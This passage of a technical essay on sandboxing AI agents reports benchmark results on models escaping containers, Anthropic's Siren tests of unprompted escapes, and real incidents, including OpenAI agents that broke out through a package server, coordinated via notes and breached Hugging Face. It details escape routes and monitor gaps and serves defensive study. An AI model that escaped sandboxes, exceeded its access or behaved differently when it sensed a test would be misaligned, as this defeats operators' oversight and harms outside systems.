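A more common problem may be that MAC isn't running at all. Privileged containers can run without it, as they do by design in the AI sandbox Daytona. Until Docker fixed a bug in April 2026, a privileged container whose owner had chosen an AppArmor profile could lose that profile when it restarted. Programs work at least as well without MAC, so nobody has an obvious reason to check. At startup, a sandbox could attempt something its policy forbids and refuse to run the agent if the attempt succeeds.

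Sometimes a designer has to choose between MAC and another defense. Mirantis, which sells a version of Docker's engine, added support for gVisor in 2026 but warns that gVisor is incompatible with SELinux. It tells users to turn SELinux off for each container that uses gVisor. This is probably worthwhile for untrusted code, since gVisor handles most system calls without passing them to the host's kernel. But if code escapes from gVisor, SELinux won't limit which of the host's files it can reach.

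## What tests of AI agents show

The exploits that Lin and colleagues ran in 2018 were fixed programs, but an AI agent can adapt when something blocks it. Researchers have therefore begun to test agents directly. Some tests check whether a model can escape when told to, and others check whether it tries to without being told.

Whether a model's ability and inclination to escape matter depends on the threat. Without an attacker, a model will escape only if it is both able and inclined to. If an attacker controls the agent through prompt injection, the attacker supplies the intention, so only the model's ability matters. A malicious package can contain a ready-made exploit, in which case neither may matter.

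### SandboxEscapeBench

The main test of AI agents' ability to escape sandboxes is SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released in March 2026. AISI describes it as the first systematic test of its kind in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) explain the design and report the results in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*.

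Each of the 18 tasks starts with a virtual machine that holds a secret string in a text file. The virtual machine runs a container with one deliberate weakness, and the model gets a command line inside it. The model is usually root in the container and can reach the internet, but it has no search tool. The model is told that it is in a container and must get out and read the file, but not what the weakness is. A run counts as a success only if the model submits the exact string. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, which protects the researchers' own systems.

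One security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long they would take a professional who knows about container escapes. The easiest should take under ten minutes and the hardest an hour or two. Two other experts rated the tasks independently and mostly agreed, never differing by more than two points.

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five runs per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run. The two strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in every completed run at levels 1 and 2, and in about 40% of runs at level 3. Marchand and colleagues report no successes at levels 4 and 5, but their full results list two by Opus 4.5 on a level 5 task. It is unclear why the two differ. Five runs are also too few to show that a model can't do a task. By the researchers' confidence intervals, a model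 that fails all five could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

Marchand and colleagues soon had to update the paper with results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model succeeded at least once on all 18 tasks, including the five at the two hardest levels. Its limit was 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original, so some of the improvement may come from the higher limit. It succeeded in 76 of its 90 runs. In the other 14, the sandbox stopped responding because the model had broken it while trying to get out. The researchers count these as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and end the agent's work.

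The paper gives several success rates for Opus 4.5. The main text gives 49%, which fits 44 successes in 90 planned runs. The full results give 52%, which fits the same 44 successes in 84 completed runs. A later passage gives 56% of runs, but this seems to be the share of tasks the model solved at least once (10 of 18). If so, the share of tasks solved rose from 56% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Mythos Preview, while the share of successful runs rose from about half to 84%.

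### Which escapes a narrower policy would have prevented

The 18 tasks involve two kinds of weakness. Ten rely on a flaw with a CVE number, meaning an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. The other eight need no flaw in any software. In those, somebody has given the container a permission that lets it control the host, or has left a control interface within its reach:

- One container runs in privileged mode, and another can give orders to Docker itself.
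- One can write to the host's configuration folder.
- One holds an account that may create new containers on a Kubernetes cluster.
- One shares the host's process list and may debug the processes on it.
- Three have a single powerful Linux capability each, such as CAP_SYS_ADMIN or the one for loading kernel modules.

Adding up the per-task results for seven of the models gives these totals:

| Model | Token limit per run | Escapes without a CVE | Escapes with a CVE |
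|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 16 of 40 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 36 of 40 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 39 of 40 | 5 of 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 38 of 38 | 6 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 36 of 40 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 40 of 40 | 19 of 50 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 39 of 40 | 37 of 50 |

Across the nine models in the first round, 213 of the 224 escapes (95%) were on the eight tasks without a CVE, which relied on excess grants. For Mythos Preview, the share was 39 of 76 (51%). Without those tasks, the earlier models would have escaped only 11 times in total, and Mythos Preview 37 times. Removing excess grants would therefore have prevented nearly all escapes in this benchmark at the start of 2026, but only about half of Mythos Preview's a few months later.

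Capability minimization removes the first kind of weakness by definition, provided that the task doesn't need the permission. Running a project's tests needs none of the eight. But an agent whose job is to build and start containers may legitimately need to send commands to Docker, and then the dangerous permission isn't excessive. The designer has to find another way to do the job, such as giving the agent its own Docker installation inside a virtual machine.

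Whether minimization helps with the other ten depends on where each flaw is. Three are in container runtimes, two in Kubernetes and five in the Linux kernel. One of the kernel flaws is in the code behind the bpf call and another requires CAP_NET_RAW. A designer could block the call and withhold the capability with little disruption. A filter would probably not stop Dirty COW, and it does little about flaws in the software that starts containers. The obvious fix for most of these flaws is to install the patch, which Marchand and colleagues also recommend.

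The two groups overlap, because some of the tasks with a CVE also include an excess grant. In the task about the bpf flaw, the researchers gave the container CAP_SYS_ADMIN and switched off its seccomp filter. In a run on one of the runtime flaws, GPT-5 also found seccomp disabled. An ordinary Docker configuration might therefore have stopped a few of the escapes in the right-hand column.

### What the benchmark can't settle

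The most direct way to measure the value of minimization would be to run the same agent on the same task under a broad policy and then a narrow one, which Marchand and colleagues did not do. The shares above come from sorting the tasks afterwards, and are accurate only if an agent denied one way out would not have found another.

Two accidents during development bear on that assumption. In one task, a model used a second, easier kernel flaw that the researchers hadn't intended to include. They removed the interface that led to it and left the intended flaw in place, and none of the nine original models then solved the task. In the other accident, Opus 4.5 was given a kernel with the bpf flaw but escaped through Dirty COW, because the kernel was old enough to contain both. Blocking the bpf call would not have stopped that escape. Removing an interface can therefore make an escape much harder,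 but on a badly outdated kernel the agent may use a different flaw.

Models also found two unintended ways out of the container that involved no exploit. They logged in to the surrounding virtual machine over the network, using default credentials that its software makers had published. The container could reach the login service because nobody had thought to block it. Counting blocked system calls would not have revealed this unneeded network access.

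The weaknesses were planted and each had a known exploit, so the success rates don't estimate how often an agent would escape from a sandbox in normal use. Marchand and colleagues also caution against applying the rates to production systems with active defenses. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, outside testers found that the model failed to discover new exploits in a properly configured sandbox with current patches. The same model had exploited every planted weakness, which suggests that configuration and patching still provided substantial protection in April 2026.

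An incident with a later model, Mythos 5.1, may weaken that reassurance. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. The company rated the incident as low severity.

### How cheaply an agent can keep trying

Many agent runs in SandboxEscapeBench cost only about a dollar. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. On the harder tasks, the success rate levelled off in the longest runs, largely because the models had crashed their sandboxes.

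Repeating a run also raises an agent's chance of escaping. Mythos Preview solved one of the level 4 tasks in only one of five runs. If its true success rate were 20% and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be 67% in five runs and 89% in ten. This weakens the argument for any filter that is justified by blocking most known flaws.

The researchers also tried telling the models which weakness was present. Opus 4.5 then succeeded about twice as often on hard tasks and used far fewer tokens. GPT-5 hardly improved, except when its token budget was small. Disclosing a new kernel flaw gives every agent with internet access a similar hint, so the days before a patch arrives are probably more dangerous than they were when a person had to write the exploit.

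A model's score on a test of ability depends partly on whether it cooperates. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with about 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also used refusal language in about 46% of its runs, often asking for proof of authorization, and it gave up early in 92% of its failures. Its score may therefore reflect its willingness more than its ability, and someone who overcame those refusals might get considerably better results.

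### Whether a model tries to leave

The models in SandboxEscapeBench were told to escape. Anthropic built the Siren evaluation to find out what models do without that instruction. It gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes these scenarios as deliberately tempting.

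The news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 weakened sandboxes, which are built from namespaces, Docker containers, gVisor and virtual machines. The bait might be a file, a login credential or a simulated internet service. The task description may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but it never tells the model to leave the sandbox or permits it to use what is outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weakened one. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

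Anthropic counts three kinds of model behavior: reaching outside the sandbox or attempting to, using what the model finds there, and using it without any reasonable grounds for thinking this was allowed. Anthropic calls the third kind misaligned.

The percentages depend heavily on which of these behaviors one counts. According to Help Net Security's November 2026 report on the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. These seem to be figures for the second kind of behavior. For misaligned use, 杨 gives 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Those same recent models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios.

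The newer models rarely take the bait after they reach it, which Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, describes less accurately as a lower tendency to escape. This is a real improvement, but a security engineer would still worry about a model that leaves the sandbox in a quarter of cases, even if it then behaves well, because an attacker who took control of the model could use the same gap.

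Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models do better, but its researchers think training data and practice environments with clear boundaries may have helped. In tests, models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often when their instructions described it, listed its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked a permission. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate fell to about 2% or lower. When Anthropic also added a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action before it ran, misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

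The effect of the instructions suggests that the limits had been unclear to many of the models. In an engineering article, Anthropic says it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to get a job done, and that more capable models are better at "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". Writing the restrictions down takes little effort, so anyone who runs agents should probably do it. But written restrictions don't remove any permissions. They work only while the model follows its operator's instructions, which a prompt injection is meant to prevent, and they have no effect on a hostile program the agent has just installed. Anthropic warns that these measures can't replace configuring and patching the sandbox.

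Siren's rates don't carry over to ordinary work, as Anthropic also points out. The scenarios contain weaknesses and bait that most sandboxes lack, which should make the rates too high. The rates could be too low if the models noticed the test and behaved better as a result. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) looks at a separate set of behavioral audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the system card gives little idea of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes what the model does. Without that information, it is hard to know how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% would occur in real use.

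Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models acted outside their limits on real systems after a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude models also did this in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI test that deliberately allowed internet access.

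The figures for Mythos also apply to Fable, which far more people use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model, with safeguards added to Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards may stop Fable from writing an exploit, but an agent can get through many of the gaps in a badly configured sandbox without one.

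### Narrower policies or a stronger boundary

To keep capable agents from escaping a container, a designer can remove more of the container's permissions or put a second kernel around it. Large cloud providers usually add the second kernel, using microVMs or gVisor. Marchand and colleagues note that much of the open-source software for running agents still relies on ordinary Docker containers for speed and compatibility. They recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

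According to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its guidance on cloud services and containers, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers an ordinary container generally too weak a boundary on its own. The NCSC treats a hypervisor as the bare minimum and also recommends a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges that the software doesn't need.

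On August 20, 2026, after several incidents with AI models, the NCSC published interim advice on AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and will later replace this advice with formal guidance. SC Magazine UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* adds that organizations should not rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, and that agents in higher-risk uses should have access only to essential resources. The advice is sensible, but it includes no measurement of how much safety the built-in safeguards or the access limits add.

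The case for the second kernel rests partly on estimates such as Jang and colleagues' finding that separate-kernel sandboxes had several times less exposure than ordinary runtimes. SandboxEscapeBench offers only limited support. All the successful escapes ended inside a virtual machine, the arrangement that the NCSC recommends, but the secret string was in that virtual machine, so the task did not require going any further. Marchand and colleagues also put escapes from the hypervisor out of scope.

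Six days after the NCSC's interim advice, Dinaburg, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, published a test in which the agent had a reason to escape. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model specialized in cybersecurity escaped from a virtual machine three times. Before the third escape, Dinaburg had rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code with only the necessary features.

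The last escape counts against capability minimization as well as virtual machines, because removing the unneeded features was a form of minimization and the agent found previously unknown flaws in what remained. The agent had also tried another route, but a mandatory access control rule in AppArmor blocked it, so the agent switched to something the rule didn't cover.

Some of the conditions favored the agent. It started on the host, outside the virtual machine, and could log in to the virtual machine. Dinaburg restarted the computer whenever a failed attempt froze it, and had switched off the host kernel's protections against processor flaws. An agent confined to the virtual machine would know less about the host and might be detected after its first crash. The test also covered only one model on one machine. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a virtual machine would hold an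 agent like this one indefinitely, and Dinaburg recommends treating such agents like skilled, persistent human attackers.

An ordinary container is still not the better choice, since an agent that can find new flaws in virtual machine software can presumably find them in the Linux kernel too. A virtual machine's separate kernel also limits the damage from some excess permissions, because a privileged container inside a virtual machine controls only that virtual machine. But an agent inside a virtual machine can use a stolen password or permission to create containers on a Kubernetes cluster just as well as an agent outside one, and only a narrower policy can take those away.

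Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude. The Claude.ai service uses gVisor, and Anthropic also keeps credentials out of its sandboxes because "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". This protection doesn't depend on the model's intentions or on the kernel being free of flaws, though an agent that escaped the sandbox might find credentials elsewhere on the host.

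The cryptographer Matthew Green takes up the dispute in a blog post, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), which he describes as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He begins with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Their sandbox allowed only one route to the network, through a server that supplied software packages, and they got out through flaws in that server. A second kernel would not have closed that route, and a narrower policy could have closed it only by cutting the agents off from the packages.

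## Attacks that pass through what the sandbox still allows

Capability minimization keeps every permission the task needs, such as the agents' access to OpenAI's package server, so an attack that uses one of them can succeed even under a perfectly minimal policy. Other attacks use permissions that the designer thought were harmless. The published cases fall into six patterns, and the table shows how much a narrower system call filter or mandatory access control (MAC) policy on the sandboxed code would help against each.

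| What the policy failed to cover | Narrower system call filter | Narrower MAC policy |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in an interface the task needs | Helps partly | Helps partly |
| A permitted action that does the work of a forbidden one | Helps partly | Usually helps |
| A file that a trusted program outside later acts on | No difference | Helps partly |
| A value that changes between check and use | No difference | Helps only if the kernel makes the check |
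| A host tool that mishandles the sandbox's output | No difference | No difference |
| A permitted network service with flaws of its own | No difference | No difference |

### A flaw in an interface the task needs

Sometimes the flaw is in a part of the kernel that the program needs. On July 19, 2026, agents that had taken over OpenAI's package server noticed that the kernel it ran on had a recent, publicly known flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, they adapted the published exploit, escaped the server's container and became root on the machine, and could then move through the connected systems. Green points out that OpenAI had rebuilt the server earlier that month without patching the flaw, which was already weeks old.

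A narrower policy helps only if the program can run without the flawed part of the kernel, as most containers could with Copy Fail. It is unclear whether the package server needed the part that the agents attacked. The reliable fixes are to install patches quickly and to put a second kernel between the code and the host. OpenAI now requires a microVM for all research workloads of this kind.

### A permitted action that does the work of a forbidden one

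A policy can forbid an action and still permit another with the same effect, as Docker's filter did with the older socketcall.

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe similar problems in coding agents. They work for Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for such agents, and they found seven ways out of the sandboxes in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Three of the seven fit this pattern:

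- Agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could send requests to Docker on the developer's machine, and Docker could do things that the agents could not.
- Codex let certain commands run without approval because their names sounded safe. One was a Git command that normally just displays information but can do more with other options.
- Antigravity's sandbox on Apple computers used a blocklist, which left open some features of the operating system that could start programs outside the sandbox.

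A narrower policy would have stopped the first attack. A seccomp filter can't distinguish Docker's socket from other local sockets, but a MAC rule can block that one socket without affecting tasks that don't use Docker. An allowlist would probably have stopped the Antigravity attack too, so both cases support capability minimization.

The Git case is harder. Cohen and colleagues recommend judging the whole command, including its options, the folder it runs in, the configuration it loads and its possible side effects. This is better than judging only the name, but Git has so many options that a checker will probably miss some. Running approved commands inside the same sandbox as everything else seems safer, because a MAC rule then limits what they can change even when the checker is wrong.

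Protection also depends on which program checks access. Pirch and colleagues tested four general-purpose agents, all of which checked file access with the same privileges they used to process input. An attacker who takes over such an agent can skip its checks, but the kernel's checks don't have this weakness.

### A file that a trusted program outside later acts on

The other four findings involve no forbidden action. The agent writes a file inside the project folder, as the policy allows, and a program outside the sandbox later runs the file or follows instructions in it. In one case, Cursor's agent could alter the project's copy of the Python interpreter. Cursor's Python extension, which was not in the sandbox, then ran that copy while looking for Python installations. The other three involved settings for Git, an agent's automatic hooks and tasks in the VS Code editor.

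A system call filter makes no difference here, because writing a dangerous settings file takes the same calls as writing any other file. MAC helps partly, since it can make known settings files read-only, but somebody has to think of every file that an outside program might act on. Cursor's sandbox had path rules that were supposed to cover Git's settings, but the agent could get around them because Git doesn't require its folder to have the usual name. An agent may also have a good reason to edit some of these files, such as when a developer asks it to set up a build task.

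Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the user before an agent creates or changes anything that the host will run automatically. They also suggest running the helper programs under the agent's own policy where possible. The second fix is stronger because it doesn't depend on a complete list of dangerous files or on a user who reads every prompt.

The researchers list five of the seven findings as fixed. Google downgraded the two in Antigravity because it considered them hard to exploit, as an attacker would have to trick the user or get the user to trust a repository that contains a prompt injection. That seems a weak reason to leave a vulnerability unfixed in a coding agent, because developers often work with code from strangers. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* also reports the downgrade.

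### A value that changes between check and use

A program may check and approve a value, then read it again when it acts. If hostile code changes the value in between, the program acts on a value it never approved. Seccomp and Sandlock are designed to avoid this error.

Docker's copy command retrieves files from a container. Imperva's *CopyEscape* reports that the command looked up the same file path more than once while packaging the files, and that code in a running container could change what the path referred to between lookups. This was half of the flaw that Docker numbered CVE-2026-17106.

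A narrower filter would not have helped, since the attacker only had to rearrange the container's own files, which installers and build tools do routinely. MAC defends well when the sandbox's own access check has this problem, because the kernel checks the object it is about to use. Here the mistake was in Docker's code on the host, so a rule on the container would have made no difference. Stopping the container before copying prevents the race. For a lasting fix, Imperva recommends having the kernel guarantee where a write can go, instead of comparing the text of two paths.

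### A host tool that mishandles the sandbox's output

People run agents for their output, such as a patch, a test report or a compiled program, and a tool on the host has to fetch it. That tool normally has the user's permissions, so a bug in it can give the sandboxed code access to the user's files.

The second half of CVE-2026-17106 was a bug of this kind. When Docker unpacked the files on the host, a malicious container could make it create or overwrite files outside the folder the user had chosen. The attacker could change anything the user could change, and could take over the machine if an administrator ran the copy on Linux. Docker later confirmed that the copy command in Docker Sandboxes, its product for AI agents, was also vulnerable.

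The attack started only when somebody copied a file, which developers and automated build systems do routinely. Imperva warns that investigators could also have set it off by copying evidence from a suspicious container.

On a Mac, Docker runs containers inside a virtual machine with a separate kernel, but even that didn't help, because the program that unpacks copied files runs on the Mac itself. Docker mishandled the hostile files after they had left the virtual machine through a channel that exists to let files out.

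A policy on the copying tool could have prevented this while still allowing the copy, which no policy on the container could have done. If the tool can write only to the destination folder, the same bug does much less damage. Imperva similarly advises against copying as an administrator and recommends using a disposable account or virtual machine to retrieve suspicious files. This is still capability minimization, but for a program outside the sandbox that few people would think to restrict.

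Docker took four months to repair the flaw, which Imperva reported on April 11, 2026. The first fix, released on July 30, broke other functions and needed follow-up releases. Docker fixed Docker Sandboxes on August 6 and Docker Desktop on August 10.

### A permitted network service with flaws of its own

A sandbox with no direct internet access may still be able to reach a server that has it. If that server has a flaw, code in the sandbox can exploit the flaw to reach whatever the server can reach.

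OpenAI's research containers installed software through Artifactory, JFrog's package server. OpenAI ran the server internally so that the containers wouldn't have to contact public package sites. Some workloads could also fetch web pages through a controlled cache.

Agents began misusing the server in May 2026 without exploiting any flaw. One agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The shared login OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them upload files. An ordinary review of permissions might have caught this unneeded access.

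By May 26 agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' network scans, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took the server offline only after the agents' traffic crashed it in early July. It then removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make.

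These narrower permissions held for less than two days. On July 8, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server and resumed their message board by writing notes in folder names. The next day, an agent became root on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt even though the container had failed, so the agent went through the package server, which was exempt from the rule against outside connections.

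From there, agents searched Hugging Face for the answers to their cybersecurity test. They found login credentials that users had exposed publicly and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

Neither a narrower system call filter nor mandatory access control on the containers would have stopped the traffic to the package server, because the agents were sending ordinary requests to an address they were allowed to contact. Narrower rules for the server itself could have helped somewhat. Removing the agents' right to upload would have made it harder for them to cooperate, and restricting the server to a list of approved destinations would have made it less useful as a relay. But any container that needs live packages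 has to reach some of the server's code, and these agents were able to find new flaws in that code.

They also used more GPU time than most attackers could afford. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the total for the whole chain of events at 3 million hours. JFrog still advises its customers to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach. This seems prudent, since reusing an exploit usually takes much less work than discovering one.

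Pillar Security's *Our week of sandbox escapes had seven real work examples* treats the incident as another case of a trusted program outside the sandbox acting on something the agent influenced. The cases are similar, but their fixes differ. Cursor had to change the design because its Python extension was working as intended. JFrog could patch the known flaws in its server, although agents might find more.

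Simpler servers than Artifactory can also cause this problem. In September, according to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach a remote chatbot. Most networked programs need DNS, so it is easy to leave it open without thinking of it as a route out of the sandbox.

Vercel Sandbox, which runs code in isolation, has a related flaw. Users can list the destinations their code may contact, but the security startup AIR found that code in the sandbox could exploit the way servers handle digital certificates to make an approved server pass information to an unapproved one. The journalist Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that, according to AIR, Vercel needed time to work out a fix. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited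 the flaw but couldn't rule it out. A system call filter wouldn't stop this attack either. Until a fix is available, users can protect themselves best by approving fewer destinations and keeping secrets out of the sandbox.

### How the laboratories removed internet access

After the break-in, OpenAI first blocked all outgoing traffic from its research containers and removed the package server from them. It concluded that having no direct internet access "proved insufficient" when code could exploit shared services to get online indirectly. It planned to isolate, restrict or replace those services and to enforce network limits at two independent layers, so that one failure would not open a route out. It also expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

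In October 2026 OpenAI went further and ended live internet access for frontier training. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that this followed a series of incidents. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring systems and internet infrastructure security.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement as a set of offline environments. OpenAI had its strongest models attack them, and the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Removing a permission from the policy therefore did not remove every way of getting the same access, and OpenAI had to search for the remaining ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from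 November, presents sandboxing as one layer of protection alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations earlier in October. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions in tests and in internal use.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a somewhat different problem from OpenAI's, found through an automated search of records from recent evaluations. In those that used its own sandbox tooling, the company found no examples of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. If the search was thorough, Anthropic's models were mostly using access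 that nobody had meant to give them, and a narrower policy would have prevented that. The company has added a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape or aggressively probe a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

Both laboratories took away a permission that some tasks used. This goes beyond capability minimization and can give agents a reason to look for another way out. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. The cybersecurity test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A laboratory that cuts off the internet should therefore also remove or rewrite the tasks that can't be done without it.

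## What a narrow policy costs in usefulness

A laboratory that cuts off internet access can rewrite the test tasks that need it, but a developer who wants a working program usually can't change the task. A narrow policy causes developers four problems: some tasks fail, programs run more slowly, somebody has to write and update the rules, and the agent has to stop and ask whenever it needs something the rules don't cover. Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, an agent that is allowed to ask for extra permissions will fail less often but interrupt the developer more.

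### Tasks that fail

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurement in *Permission Denied*. They ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Each agent tried each task three times under each of three policies. Under the open policy, the agent ran as root, could write anywhere and could contact any site. The middle policy made the agent an ordinary user and changed nothing else. The strictest policy also limited the network to 205 domains that developers commonly use, made most folders outside the workspace read-only and removed every Linux capability.

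Under the strictest policy, the success rates of all 12 agents fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, from 82.0% to 74.9%, but one pass through the tasks cost $123 instead of $46. GPT-5.6 Luna's costs hardly rose, but its success rate fell from 71.9% to 53.9%.

Seven tasks became impossible. Six required the agent to put files in system folders, and the seventh needed a file from Hugging Face, which wasn't among the 205 domains. The table shows the results for the other 82.

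| Outcome | Open policy | Ordinary user | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About three-quarters of the drop in success came from removing root access. An agent on a developer's own machine usually runs without root, so a sandbox there may reduce success by less than these totals.

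The losses were also easy to predict from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy. On the 50 of 82 tasks where it did, the agents' success rate fell by only 2 points, which could be noise. On the other 32, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before tightening a policy, someone could therefore run the project's usual build and test scripts under the stricter version to see what breaks.

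When something blocked the agents, they rarely gave up and usually looked for workarounds, such as building a tool from source when they couldn't install it. When the task was to compile CompCert, a C compiler, Luna's success rate stayed at about 84%, but the median cost nearly tripled. The agents didn't know about the restrictions in advance and had nobody to ask. Telling agents about the limits reduced escapes in Anthropic's Siren tests. It might also save some of this effort, but Davidovich and colleagues didn't try it.

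Errors in the benchmark caused some of the failures. In one task, agents compiled the database SQLite in their workspace, but the checking program searched only the location where root would have installed it. Correcting the check raised the success rate under the strictest policy from 0% to 81%, compared with 97% under the open policy. A developer could have the same problem with older scripts that only work if tools are in system folders.

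*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports smaller tests in which attacks caused no observed harm in a restrictive sandbox, but agents did the useful work in only 6 of 8 harmless cases in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Singh and Srinivasa designed the tasks to study conflicts between useful work and unwanted effects, such as an agent having to upload a status report from a sandbox with no network, so ordinary work would probably suffer less.

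No published study appears to measure how an agent's success changes when only its system call filter or mandatory access control (MAC) policy is narrowed. Davidovich and colleagues restricted the network, the file system and administrator powers, but didn't measure how much this improved security. Tests of sysfilter and Confine showed that filtered programs mostly keep working, but those filters were tailored to programs chosen in advance.

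### Slower running

Filtering system calls slows programs only a little. When DeMarinis and colleagues timed sysfilter's filters, SPEC, a standard set of processor benchmarks, ran at most 1% slower. The web server Nginx, which makes far more system calls, handled up to 18% fewer requests in the worst setting, where the kernel interpreted the filter instead of compiling it and the filter checked each call against the allowlist one entry at a time. Searching the list more efficiently cut the loss to 7%. With compiled filters, the loss was at most 6% with either search method. Turning on a protection against one processor flaw slowed Nginx by roughly another 10%. The Nginx slowdowns are probably near the worst case for a coding agent, which spends much of its time waiting for the model.

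Start-up time matters more, because an agent runs so many short commands. Wang and Zheng give these approximate times for starting a sandbox:

| Sandbox | Time to start |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap (lightweight Linux sandboxes) | 30 ms |
| Firecracker (microVM) | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Rootless Docker (runs without administrator rights) | 300 ms |

The paper's own benchmark covered only Sandlock and ordinary Docker, so the figures in the other rows are rougher. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new rootless Docker container for each command would add about 9 seconds of waiting each minute, compared with about 0.2 seconds for Sandlock.

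An agent can avoid the startup delay by keeping one container open for a whole session, but then every command has all the permissions that any command in the session needs. A sandbox that starts quickly makes it practical to give each command its own policy.

Sandlock adds little overhead once it is running. Redis ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside it, but at about 76% of that speed in Docker. Sending small messages through Sandlock's supervisor raised the round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a request to a language model takes. These are the developers' own results from one workstation.

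### Different permissions for each step

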